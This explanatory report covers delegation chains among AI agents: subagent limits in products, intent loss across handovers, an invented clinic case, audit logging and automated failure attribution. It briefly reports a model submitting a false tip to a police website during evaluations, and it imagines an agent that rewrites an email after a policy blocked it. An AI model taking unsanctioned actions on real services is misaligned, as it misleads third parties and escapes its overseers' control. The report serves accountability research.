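# Delegation chains among AI agents: accountability, human control and the loss of human skills

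## What is a delegation chain among AI agents?

A delegation chain is a sequence in which a task passes from a person to an AI agent, and from that agent to further agents or people. If an agent hands out several parts of the task at once, the chain branches into a tree. The delegator hands over a task, the delegatee takes it on, and the principal is the person or organisation for whom the whole chain acts. Delegation chains are now common in programming tools, and some protocols let them run between companies. These chains matter because whoever does the work may be several steps removed from anyone who saw the original request.

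### Agents, orchestrators and subagents

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps, without a person directing each one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the mechanism as a loop. A language model produces a plan, the surrounding software turns the plan into an action such as a search or a calendar change, the result goes back to the model as new input, and the loop starts again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop. Reid and colleagues use "plan" as shorthand for output that would count as planning if a person had produced it. The word doesn't imply that the model understands or intends anything, and this caution matters when assigning blame.

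An agent can start another agent as one of the actions in its loop. An agent that splits a task and assigns the parts is an orchestrator, and an agent that carries out one part for it is a subagent. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a small research system built for long web searches, shows the handover between them clearly. The main agent writes a brief, which is the only information the subagent has about the investigation when it starts. The subagent runs its own searches and returns a report, but the main agent does not receive the steps behind it. Because the subagent relies on the brief, Lan and colleagues instruct the main agent to write it as if to a new collaborator, with the reason for the subtask, what is already known and which leads have failed. They also require a source for every important conclusion in the report, because the main agent has no other way to check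 it.

Commercial products work much the same way. In Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, a subagent normally sees neither the earlier conversation nor the files the main agent has read, according to the company's *Create custom subagents*. A special kind of subagent, called a "fork", does inherit the conversation. By March 2026 the pattern was widespread among coding agents, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog.

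*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), distinguishes three kinds of link in a chain by who delegates to whom. A person can delegate to an agent by typing a request. An agent can delegate to another agent, either down a hierarchy or to a peer. An agent can also delegate to a person. Ride-hailing and logistics companies already use software to allocate and sequence their workers' tasks, and the paper cites research linking such systems to stress and worse jobs.

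In today's agent tools, an agent often delegates a small decision to a person by asking for approval. The person must then judge whether the agent should go ahead, and may know less about the matter than the decision requires. When a background subagent in Claude Code reaches an action that needs permission, a prompt naming the subagent appears in the user's main session. If the user grants permission for the rest of the session, the grant covers every agent in that session. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, a request can appear from a subagent whose work the user is not currently viewing, though OpenAI's *Subagents* explains how to open that work before answering.

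### Splitting a task and delegating it

Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegation goes beyond planning how to divide a job, because it also assigns authority and responsibility for each part and so raises the question of who answers for the result. Authority here means the power to take actions that have real effects, such as spending money or changing a booking. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, reaches a compatible view from the theory of organisations. Someone who delegates gains the use of another's expertise and gives up some direct control, but still has a stake in the consequences. On this account, delegation redistributes responsibility but never removes it.

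One could argue that much of what happens inside these products is not delegation. Lan and colleagues take roughly this view of their own system. They class the whole system as one agent managing its memory, with the brief and the report as a form of compression, because the subagents are the same model running in a fresh context. That seems a fair description of a system that only searches and reads.

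The picture of one agent managing its own memory fits badly once a subagent can change things. Codex subagents inherit the user's current sandbox policy, which limits what the software may touch, and any changes the user made to approvals during the session. In Claude Code, switching off permission prompts for the main conversation also switches them off for its subagents. Authority therefore passes down the chain even when the delegating agent and the subagent run the same model, and the person who granted it may not know how many agents now hold it. The picture does not fit at all when the agent receiving the task belongs to another company.

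Authority can also pass down a chain with little scrutiny. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without deliberation. For a current model, this is roughly any request that does not trigger a safety rule. If agent A slightly misreads a request and passes it to B, which passes it to C, each may comply and act as an "unthinking router". Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should learn to recognise requests that are permitted but ambiguous, and then challenge the delegator or ask a person. They do not test whether current agents can do this.

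### How deep and how wide chains are in late 2026

Depth is the number of layers of agents below the one the person addressed, and width is the number of agents working at the same time. Developers set default limits on both. Besides Claude Code and Codex, the table includes OpenClaw, an open-source agent popular with consumers, and the Kimi agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The limits for OpenClaw come from its documentation, and those for Kimi come from Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*.

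| Product | Depth | Width | What starts a subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic, November 2026) | Three layers by default | 20 running at once by default, with no cap on the session's total | The main agent or a subagent above the depth limit, with or without a request from the user |
| Codex (OpenAI, June 2026) | One layer by default | Six open threads by default | The main agent, when the user explicitly asks |
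| OpenClaw (OpenClaw, September 2026) | A cap in the settings | Five active children per agent by default | Any agent above the cap |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI, August 2026) | One orchestrator directing the rest | Up to 300 subagents | The orchestrator |

The software enforces depth limits by withholding the tool for spawning subagents from agents at the bottom layer. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, found this arrangement in Codex, and the Claude Code and OpenClaw documentation describes it too. OpenClaw limits width, the number of children an agent can have, for each agent separately, so where the depth cap allows a second layer, five children with five children each already make thirty agents. Moonshot advertises its swarm as an organisation "designed by AI, not humans", in which the user does not decide how the work is divided.

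In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how agents use subagents in practice by running Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code on 354 programming tasks, with subagents switched on and off. On the hardest tasks in the most demanding set, Claude Code created about 134 subagents per task, with a peak of about 25 running at once. The default limit of 20 does not apply in the mode they used. Kimi Code created 67 per task, with a peak of 37. Codex averaged between one and three at its busiest, although the tested version also let subagents delegate further.

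In one of their runs, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. After 17 minutes, the main agent assigned 22 commands to 20 subagents. All 20 started within 11 seconds, which left very little time for anyone to read their briefs before work began. The main agent then waited for the entire batch, but only two subagents had reported back when time ran out. The unfinished program passed 92 of 440 tests.

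Agents seem to delegate much less in everyday use. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) analysed logs of 7,244 Claude Code and Codex sessions and found that 7.8% of them started a subagent. Three quarters of the rounds that started any subagents started exactly one, the average was 1.49, and no subagent had a subagent of its own. The paper calls these structures "almost flat". The two studies are compatible, since Li and colleagues picked long tasks, turned delegation on and asked for the highest effort, while this paper covered whatever users were doing. The logs are from before mid-September 2026, so they cannot show how much people now use the three layers that Claude Code allows.

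There may also be a reason for chains to stay shallow. One mathematical model weighs the findings lost at each layer against the errors that reach the top agent. With rates measured from real logs, the best number of tiers, counting the top agent as one, was two for a typical session and three for a session larger than 99% of the rest. The model makes strong simplifying assumptions, such as treating any single error at the top as total failure, but it suggests that as jobs grow, widening the tree becomes worthwhile much sooner than deepening it.

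### Chains that cross company boundaries

All of these subagents run inside one product, under one user's account. Reid and colleagues sort agent systems by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may operate under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. They also consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found that as of mid-2026 companies rarely connected agents to one another by design, except in coding tools. In some customer-service systems, one agent routed queries to a specialist agent, but it usually passed along the full original text, which left little room for misunderstanding.

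The tools for building longer chains do exist, however. Agent2Agent, an open protocol, lets agents from different makers find each other and exchange tasks. An agent that accepts a task may pass part of it to another agent, which may pass it on again. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling transactions between agents, gives the example of a logistics agent with a mandate to book freight below a fee ceiling. The breach happens three links down the chain, where there is no merchant of record and no way to raise a dispute. The consequence could fall on the agent that first delegated the job, the one that executed it or one in between that rerouted it, and the protocol alone does not determine which.

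Zhu and Cai (2026) conclude in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of the literature up to August 2026, that such protocols let agents work together but do not establish that the delegation deserves trust. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a credential can be valid even when the action has drifted from what the user authorised. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the loss of the user's intent as compounding with every handover.

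### An invented case: the clinic's closed week

The following invented case is somewhat ahead of the practice that Reid and colleagues found. A clinic is about to close for a week, except for one doctor who will stay to see urgent patients. The manager asks her assistant agent to move the week's 400 appointments to later dates, except the medically urgent ones. The assistant cannot change bookings itself, so it passes the job to the scheduling agent of the company that supplies the clinic's booking software. The scheduling agent can move appointments but cannot rank them by medical urgency, so it passes the sorting to another company's triage agent. The triage agent returns a list of appointments that can wait, and the scheduling agent shows it to the clinic's receptionist with a button to approve it. She has people waiting at the desk, and she approves the list with one click. One patient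 on the list needed to see a doctor that week, but the appointment is moved with the others, and the delay seriously harms the patient.

This chain contains all three kinds of link: a person delegates to an agent, agents delegate twice to other agents, and an agent hands the final judgement to a person. The chain is small compared with those in Claude Code, at only three agents deep and one agent wide. It is difficult because it crosses company boundaries and because of the task itself. Tomašev and colleagues list verifiability and reversibility among the features that should govern how a task is delegated. This task is hard to verify, because checking the sorting means going back to the medical records, and hard to reverse, because the patient cannot get the lost time back. The patient also delegated nothing, and Zhu and Cai insist on distinguishing such people from the delegator and the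 human operator and giving them their own routes to complaint and remedy.

In this case, responsibility, accountability and liability can fall on different parties, although people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. Responsibility means being the one who can fairly be credited or blamed for an action or outcome. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome to someone entitled to ask, and to face the consequences. Liability is the legal duty to pay for or repair a harm. The manager is plainly accountable because the patient can demand an explanation from her, even though she never saw the list. Liability may fall on the clinic as a business, or on one of the two software companies, whether or not any individual there did something blameworthy. Responsibility is the hardest to assign. The receptionist performed the last human act before the harm, but she had a list of names,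 a queue and no medical training.

Better records would help only in part. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which raises the same puzzle with one agent asking another to delete a file, recommends logging the caller's identity, the task, the authorisation, the time and the outcome of every such request. The log would show who asked whom for what, but not who deserves the blame or who should pay. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to be answerable for each agent, which would make three parties answerable in the clinic's case. But they also hold that failures in such systems do not always break down into failures of single agents. If the urgent patient was missed in the handover between two companies, each could truthfully report that its own agent had worked as designed.

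Who is accountable for what happened to the patient? Did control rest with the manager, who could have stopped the job but did not see the list, or with the receptionist, who saw the list but could not judge it? Could anyone at the clinic still have sorted 400 appointments by hand to check the agents' work?

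## What is lost as a task passes from agent to agent?

The clinic manager's request passed through three agents before a list reached the receptionist, and the exception for urgent patients could have dropped out at any handover. In the simplest model of such losses, each handover keeps the principal's intent with probability 1 − e, so the share lost after k handovers is 1 − (1 − e)^k. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses e = 0.03 as an example, which gives a loss of about 14% after five handovers and about 26% after ten. The 3% was not measured and only illustrates how quickly small losses compound.

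### Control loss in hierarchies

The economist Oliver Williamson used the same formula in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) to explain why companies cannot grow without limit. He defined control as the fraction a of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. In a company with n levels, instructions cross n − 1 boundaries, so the top manager keeps a^(n−1) of her control and loses 1 − a^(n−1), which is the formula above with a = 1 − e and k = n − 1. The fraction can differ from link to link. In an example from *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015), 90% of instructions get through the first level intact and 95% of those get through the second, so 85.5% reach the worker intact.

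Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed stories and drawings down a line, each working from the previous person's version. In one series, eighteen people in turn redrew an owl, which ended up as a recognisable cat. Bartlett noticed that participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. Williamson added that limited attention also causes information to be lost. When a top manager adds a level of management, she has more people under her but knows less about each and gives each less detailed instructions.

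Neither cause requires anyone to shirk, and Williamson expected control loss even where subordinates want what their superiors want, so the model also applies to software. Economists usually attribute the losses from delegation to conflicting interests, but *Data Governance* assumes that an AI agent has no interests that conflict with its principal's. The book identifies three other sources of loss: nobody can write an objective down completely, the agent reads material that the principal never sees, and the principal sees results without the steps behind them.

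### What a check against the original request changes

The formula assumes that losses are independent, that no later link repairs an earlier loss, and that no link brings in new evidence. Economists have argued about repair since at least 1980, when Marris and Mueller proposed that effective monitoring could let an organisation grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than its original. The objection seems right about a monitor who sees only the latest message, but a monitor who can go back to the original request may be able to repair earlier losses.

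A small calculation shows how much this matters. The chain has ten handovers that each lose 3%, and one checker repairs four out of five of the losses it can see, a rate invented for this example.

| Where the check happens | Share of intent lost at the end |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 26% |
| After the tenth handover, against the message just before it | 24% |
| After the fifth handover, against the original request | 17% |
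| After the tenth handover, against the original request | 5% |

Comparing a message with the original request can reveal everything lost so far, whereas comparing it with the previous message achieves almost nothing because it can reveal only what the last handover lost. A check late in the chain finds the most, but by then an agent may already have moved the appointments. *Data Governance* recommends that at least one agent in a chain verify against an independent source, since otherwise agents only monitor other agents, which leaves open who monitors the monitor.

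The assumption that agents err independently is also doubtful. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a checker built on that model may miss the errors it is meant to catch. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, include such shared failures in a mathematical theory of agent teams. They also consider a chain in which no agent adds new evidence. If the first agent's estimate has a mean squared error of v₀ and each message adds distortion with variance σ², the error after L handovers is v₀ + Lσ², so relaying can preserve the signal or weaken it but cannot strengthen it.

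The error in this result grows linearly, whereas Williamson's surviving share shrinks geometrically. One model measures the error in a number and the other the survival of an instruction, but in both the loss increases as the chain gets longer. Liu, Kong and Pei allow that a chain can still be worthwhile if its stages do more than relay and each stage's contribution outweighs the distortion. They tested the theory only in simulations built on its own assumptions. In the clinic, the triage agent can add evidence by reading medical records, but the scheduling agent adds none when it forwards the triage agent's list.

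### Copying a message and rewriting it

Strong models are very good at simply passing information on. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, gave chains of agents a brief containing twelve invented facts, such as who was responsible for what and by when. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message and had to pass on the whole brief. Zeng compared five formats, from free prose to JSON, a structured data format with fixed fields. With a strong commercial model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived six handovers in every format. Asking each agent to analyse the brief before passing it on made the messages 24% to 53% longer but changed accuracy by less than two percentage points.

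The strong model's losses also did not compound as the formula predicts. In the worst format, a plain list of labels and values, the first agent lost 2.7% of the facts when it converted the prose, and later agents lost almost nothing more. A constant loss of 2.7% per handover would have reached 15% after six handovers.

A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did far worse, keeping between 61% and 82% of the facts depending on the format. The best format was ordinary prose with an instruction to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. With JSON, the model lost a fifth of the facts at the first step, then kept most of the rest. These losses matter for real chains because, as Zeng notes, companies are moving small models into such handover roles to save money.

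Zeng then planted an error in the small model's chains by replacing one person's name after the third handover. The wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. Nothing else in the message pointed to the right name, so no agent could have corrected it from the text alone.

In real handovers, agents usually rewrite the content into briefs and reports instead of just copying it. Zeng cites a study by Ao and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and suggests that the difference depends on whether stages transform the content or only pass it on.

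He offers a rough estimate for working briefs, based on 1,012 logged runs of five multi-agent systems in which other researchers had labelled the failures. About one brief in sixteen went off target. If those failures were independent, 27% of chains with five briefs would contain at least one, and 47% of chains with ten. Failures did become more common as the number of handovers rose, but the clear evidence came from only one of the five systems. The estimate may also be too high, because a run that is going wrong tends to loop, which adds extra handovers to the log. All the runs were benchmark tests, not everyday work.

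### Handing over unfinished work

Zeng's agents passed on facts they had been given, but agents often have to hand over what they have worked out so far, which is harder to write down. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied this with 56 small text-based worlds whose rules were hidden. Each attempt to explore a world, called a "life", ended when the agent ran out of moves or made a fatal mistake. In the chain, eight agents had one life each and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. For comparison, a single agent had eight lives and remembered all of them.

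All six models learned less when a chain of agents passed on notes than when a single agent kept its memory from one life to the next. After eight agents, the chain performed roughly as well as the single agent had after four lives, or after two and a half to three for two of the weaker models. Depending on the model, the notes failed to preserve between 19% and 48% of the gain from memory. The strongest model, gpt-6-astra, reached the goal in 82% of its later lives when it kept its memory and in 65% when it relied on notes.

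In Liu's study, a new agent that received the complete record of earlier lives did about as well as the agent that had lived them, so changing agents did not in itself reduce performance. Compressing the full record into 300 characters did reduce it, and for the two strongest models, writing each note from the previous note lowered it more. On the ten worlds where each of these models lost most, letting the writer consult the full record recovered 70% and 82% of the loss, with the same 300-character limit.

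Scores barely changed when Liu asked the writers to revise the inherited note, record their evidence, and keep a ledger of what they had confirmed and ruled out. Writers usually kept a correct statement from the previous note, but they added a missing one only about one time in seven. They never recorded rules that take several lives to see, because each writer had seen only one life and did not know which details would matter later.

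The chains kept improving through the last life because each agent gathered new evidence. This fits the theory that a chain can gain when its stages do more than pass information along. The worlds are small and artificial, and Liu does not claim that losses of this size carry over to real work. Still, the practical lesson of keeping the full record and writing each summary from it seems sound.

### What an orchestrator does not hear

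An orchestrator may also lose information about how the work went. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked four models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and two open models) to look up simple facts on the web, such as when a book came out or how fast an economy grew. Either one agent did all the searching, or an orchestrator handed each item to a subagent and received only its final answer.

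Delegation made little difference for older facts, which the models might have learned in training. For facts too recent to have been learned that way, a single agent got 75% right on average, compared with 66% when the orchestrator had to delegate and 64% when it could choose whether to. GPT-5's accuracy dropped the most. On growth figures for 2025, it fell from 89% with a single agent to 35% with compulsory delegation.

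Some errors began in the orchestrator's instructions to its subagent. When GPT-5, acting as orchestrator, was asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, it told its subagent to find the release year of a song with the same title. The subagent correctly gave the song's year, 2015, which was wrong for the novel. GPT-5 often added a guess about what kind of work a title referred to, and when it delegated questions about recent books, only 4% to 6% of these guesses were correct. A single agent can make the same wrong guess, but it sees the search results that contradict the guess.

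Delegation also made it harder to recover from failed lookups. When a website refused access to a page, a single agent still answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% or 52% with delegation. The single agent received the refusal directly and could try another source, while an orchestrator received that information only if the subagent reported it. In one case, the orchestrator kept sending subagents to a World Bank page that blocked them, because no subagent had reported the block.

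Unreported failures do not explain the whole gap. The items that ran into blocked pages may have differed between arrangements, and telling subagents to report their failures brought only limited gains. An orchestrator also has to respond sensibly to the reports it receives.

### Repeated edits to one document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on editing documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and sheet music. The experiment did not use a chain of different agents. Each edit came with an instruction to reverse it. For example, a model might split a ledger into one file per expense category, then merge the files back into one. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference was damage that could be measured without a human grader.

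After 20 such interactions, the three best models of early 2026 had degraded the documents by 25% on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 80.9% of the content, Claude 4.6 Opus 73.1% and GPT 5.4 71.5%. The average loss across all 19 models was 50%. Python code was an exception, as 17 of the models edited it almost without loss. Four of the models did slightly worse when given basic tools for handling files and running code.

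In this test, one model worked on a document over repeated sessions. Every instruction came directly from the experimenters, so the intent could not drift, and only the document passed from one session to the next. The test therefore shows that material can decay in a chain even when every agent fully understands its task.

About 80% of the damage came from rare errors that each lost at least ten points in one round trip, while many rounds left the document nearly intact. An average loss per step can therefore be misleading. Someone who inspects two or three early steps may well find nothing wrong and conclude that the rest is safe.

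The 25% figure is for early 2026. Newer models probably do better, since OpenAI's models went from keeping 14.7% of the content to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. The size of the improvement matters because errors kept accumulating when Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, and even GPT 5.4 had kept less than 60% of the content by the end.

### How splitting work can protect it

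Delegation can also limit the spread of mistakes. A single agent that does the whole task reads everything, and a mistake that enters its working memory can affect all its later work. A subagent's working memory disappears when the subagent finishes. The model of agent trees by He compares this benefit with the losses at each tier.

By one estimate, two tiers of agents deliver about 54% of the findings that one agent would have kept, and three tiers deliver about 29%. The estimate combines the loss from misunderstood briefs with the loss of search results between steps. An agent carries forward an estimated 57% of individual search results into its next step. Results the agent had no use for also count as lost, so the true loss is probably lower.

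The benefit can be even larger. Suppose a task involves 100 findings, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. An agent that reads all of them has a 13% chance of encountering no errors. If ten subagents read ten findings each and send up one report apiece, and each report also has a 2% chance of being wrong, the top agent's chance rises to 82%. Splitting the task can therefore give the top agent fewer findings but a more reliable basis for its answer.

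This calculation assumes that a subagent's report is no more likely to be wrong than a single raw finding, and that errors inside a subagent's memory stay there. Zeng's planted name suggests that errors do spread once they get into the message. Splitting protects the top agent if subagents filter out mistakes, but a subagent that faithfully summarises a bad source passes the mistake up in a tidier form. Splitting also helps only the top agent, not a principal whose request someone misread on the way down.

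### Why a small misreading travels

An agent further down the chain could in principle notice an odd request and ask about it. But an agent carries out any order within its zone of indifference without question, which makes this less likely. The economist Herbert Simon described something similar among employees in 1951. In a passage that van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn quote, a worker lets the boss choose what the worker does, as long as the choice is within an "area of acceptance".

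Every organisation needs such a zone, because a subordinate who disputes every instruction is of no use. The next agent would probably refuse an order to delete all the clinic's patient records. But an order that is slightly wrong looks like any other, and the agent judges only whether it is acceptable, not whether it matches what the manager wanted.

Differences in standing make this worse. In aviation and medicine, an authority gradient exists when a junior hesitates to correct a senior, or when a senior assumes the junior knows more than they do and makes a vague request. Tomašev and colleagues expect the same between agents, partly because language models tend to go along with whoever instructs them. A case from Stojanovska and colleagues seems to fit this pattern. An orchestrator asked a subagent for the release year of a film called *The Calamity Club*, which is actually a 2026 novel.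 The subagent came across evidence of the novel three times in its search results but still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator adopted that answer.

In the clinic, the meaning of "except the medically urgent ones" could be lost in much the same way. The manager means patients who need to see a doctor that week. Her assistant asks the scheduling agent to move all non-urgent appointments, which sounds equivalent. The booking software uses "urgent" for same-day requests, so the scheduling agent includes that definition when it asks the triage agent to sort the list. The triage agent applies the definition correctly and puts a patient who needs a follow-up within three days among those who can wait. If the triage agent had also failed to open the patient's record and didn't report it, the list would look the same.

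No message in this chain would trigger a safety rule, and most of the job goes well. Suppose 12 of the 400 appointments were urgent. If the agents lost the exception altogether, they would still handle 388 appointments correctly, or 97%, and all of the harm would fall among the other 12. The damage therefore depends on which part of the manager's intent is lost, and the share lost is a poor guide to it. The receptionist could have noticed the mistake only by comparing the list with the manager's own words and the medical records. An investigator who reads the messages one by one may struggle to tell which agent went wrong.

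## Can anyone tell which link caused a failure?

It is often possible to tell, but only roughly. On the standard set of failed runs, the best automated methods of 2026 identify the right agent about seven times in ten, and the right step between a third and just over half of the time. They also need a good record of what the agents passed to one another, which many systems do not keep. Some failures have several causes, so a search for a single faulty link can go wrong even with a perfect record.

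### Why the last agent is often the wrong suspect

In the clinic, the mistake first shows up in the triage agent's list, even though that agent correctly applied the definition of "urgent" that the scheduling agent had sent it. Someone who looked only at the list would suspect the wrong agent.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from a web search with a five-minute-walk condition. The orchestrator noted the condition at step 14, and the browsing agent overlooked it at step 16. The failure surfaced only at step 19, but the earlier fault could lie with the orchestrator for giving an incomplete instruction or with the browsing agent for carelessness.

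*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that blaming the last visible error confuses detecting a failure with explaining it. It recommends looking for the first upstream failure that the record can support. An early error may not be the cause, though, because a later agent may have corrected it. Wang and colleagues therefore assign no responsibility for a mistake if the run later returned to a correct state.

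### What a log must contain

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log with too little information for an investigator to work out what caused a failure. Agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on, and the add-on calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log shows B's call to the service, but not that A started the task or that the system chose the add-on while it was running.

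To trace a failure through a chain, an investigator needs to know who asked whom at each handover, and with what instruction, context and permission. Without the scheduling agent's exact instruction, the triage agent appears to be at fault. Without the context, the investigator cannot tell whether the triage agent opened the patient's record. Without the permission, they cannot tell whether the scheduling agent was allowed to move appointments before the receptionist approved. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends fields that cover most of this, but not the context.

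If a rule says that a person must approve an action and the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agents followed the rule, even if it records thousands of other events. Logs also need to record failed attempts. Nian and colleagues imagine a case in which a policy blocks an agent's email, and the agent then rewrites it and gets a person's approval. If the log shows only the sent email, nobody can distinguish this case from one in which the first email went through.

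A log may let someone replay a decision without letting them judge it. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that a useful record must also show whether the right data was available and whether the conditions for a human override applied. Even that record would show only that the receptionist clicked "approve", not whether she had checked anything.

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a log preserves delegation chains. Both count only actions that matter for policy, such as database queries, approvals and delegations. Suppose there are n such actions, and the true chain for action i has dᵢ parties, from the one that executed it back to the principal. Let rᵢ be the number of those parties that can be traced from the log, counting back from the executor until the first gap.

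- Attribution completeness is the share of actions whose whole chain the log recovers, or the number of actions with rᵢ = dᵢ, divided by n.
- Attribution chain depth is the average number of parties recovered, or (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n.

When the triage agent opens a medical record, the chain has four parties: the triage agent, the scheduling agent, the assistant and the manager. A log that recovers all four for half of these actions, and only the triage agent for the rest, has a completeness of 50% and a depth of 2.5. A log that always recovers every party except the manager has a higher depth, 3, but its completeness is zero because it never identifies the person who made the request.

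Nian and colleagues have not yet scored a deployed system on their full set of measures. In tests of their own software, recording each tool call with its arguments, output and time added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so delay seems a weak excuse for poor logs. However, the software reliably identified only the agent that made the call and recorded just part of the chain behind it. The problem gets harder across companies, since each may hold only its own part of the record. Digital signatures can protect a record from tampering but cannot supply information that was never logged.

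### A false tip that took two months to surface

An investigation can begin only once someone notices a failure. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, as Fortune (2026) reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, covered such actions on real websites. The company called their impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

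Nian and colleagues also propose a measure of delay, which runs from the violation to the earliest moment when the record is sufficient to establish it. An excellent log could therefore score close to zero even if nobody reads it for two months. The people affected care about how long it takes for someone to read the log and tell them. The clinic's patient needed a doctor within three days. After two months, even a perfect log could only help establish who should answer for the harm.

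### How automated failure attribution works

Reading long logs by hand is slow, so researchers have built methods to automate it. Each method takes the original task and a record of the agents' exchanges, divided into numbered steps, and returns one agent and one step as the cause of the failure.

The step that caused a failure is usually defined as the earliest "decisive error" in the run. A step is a decisive error if correcting it and letting the run continue from there would have led to success.

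Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, search for that step in five stages:

1. Find the step where the failure became visible, such as a wrong final answer.
2. Turn the log into a map of which steps used information from which earlier steps.
3. Trace the relevant information back from the failure, then mark where an error entered, spread or got corrected. Separately, look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress.
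4. Choose up to four suspect steps.
5. Ask a language model whether a minimal repair of each suspect step would have prevented the failure, and pick the step that best explains it.

In the clinic, this method would trace the moved appointment back through the triage agent's list to the scheduling agent's definition of "urgent", then test whether the right definition would have kept the appointment in place. If several repairs seem to work, the method applies fixed rules, for example to distinguish whoever wrote a bad plan from the agent that carried it out.

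The last stage is a prediction, since nobody repairs the step and reruns the system. The human experts who labelled the standard test data also relied on judgement. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) rerun the system with the suspected cause changed. An exact rerun requires the same model weights, software and random seeds. The output of models hosted by an outside company can vary, so repeated reruns give only a statistical estimate. This is a serious limit for chains like the clinic's, where two of the three agents belong to other companies.

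### How accurate the methods are

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the field's standard benchmark. It contains failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people marked the agent and step that caused each failure. Among the three methods tested, the best scores were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

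Those figures are now out of date. The benchmark contains 126 short runs by automatically assembled teams, averaging 8.7 steps, and 58 runs by hand-built systems, averaging 51.6 steps. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) has the best results on the short runs, and Liao and colleagues have the best results on the hand-built systems. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) also compares methods on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 longer runs averaging 156 steps.

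| Test data | Right agent | Right step | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best scores in the paper that introduced it, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams, 2026 | 71.2% | 55.2% | Bakish and colleagues |
| Who&When, hand-built systems, 2026 | 74.1% | 32.8% | Liao and colleagues |
| LongRCA, 2026 | 54.2% | 23.6% | Luo and colleagues |

The two LongRCA figures come from different methods. In the 2026 Who&When results shown here, the methods were not given the task's correct answer, which investigators of real failures often lack too. Wang and colleagues reported higher agent scores, 77.6% on the hand-built systems and 76.8% on the automatically assembled teams. But later comparisons limited to methods that work without the correct answer list their method at 72.4% and 68.8%.

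Finding the agent that caused a failure is easier than finding the exact step, because an agent usually acts several times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a method gets credit for naming the right agent even if it picks the wrong step by that agent. A company that relied on such an answer might correct an instruction that was fine and leave the faulty one in place.

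Small differences between methods mean little here. On the hand-built systems, 32.8% is 19 runs out of 58, only two more than Bakish and colleagues' method found. That method came within three steps of the right one in 84% of the short runs, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because a window of three steps either way covers most of a run that lasts about nine. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that if the labelled errors tend to sit at certain positions in a run, a method can score well by guessing the position, so it should be judged by how much it improves on such guessing.

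Accuracy depends heavily on the test data. On LongRCA, the most accurate method was off by about 35 steps on average and came within five steps only 36% of the time. *ASCon* (2026), using a different set of failures, reports 81.6% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 63.9% in identifying the step. People most need help with long runs, so the LongRCA results are probably the better guide to hard cases.

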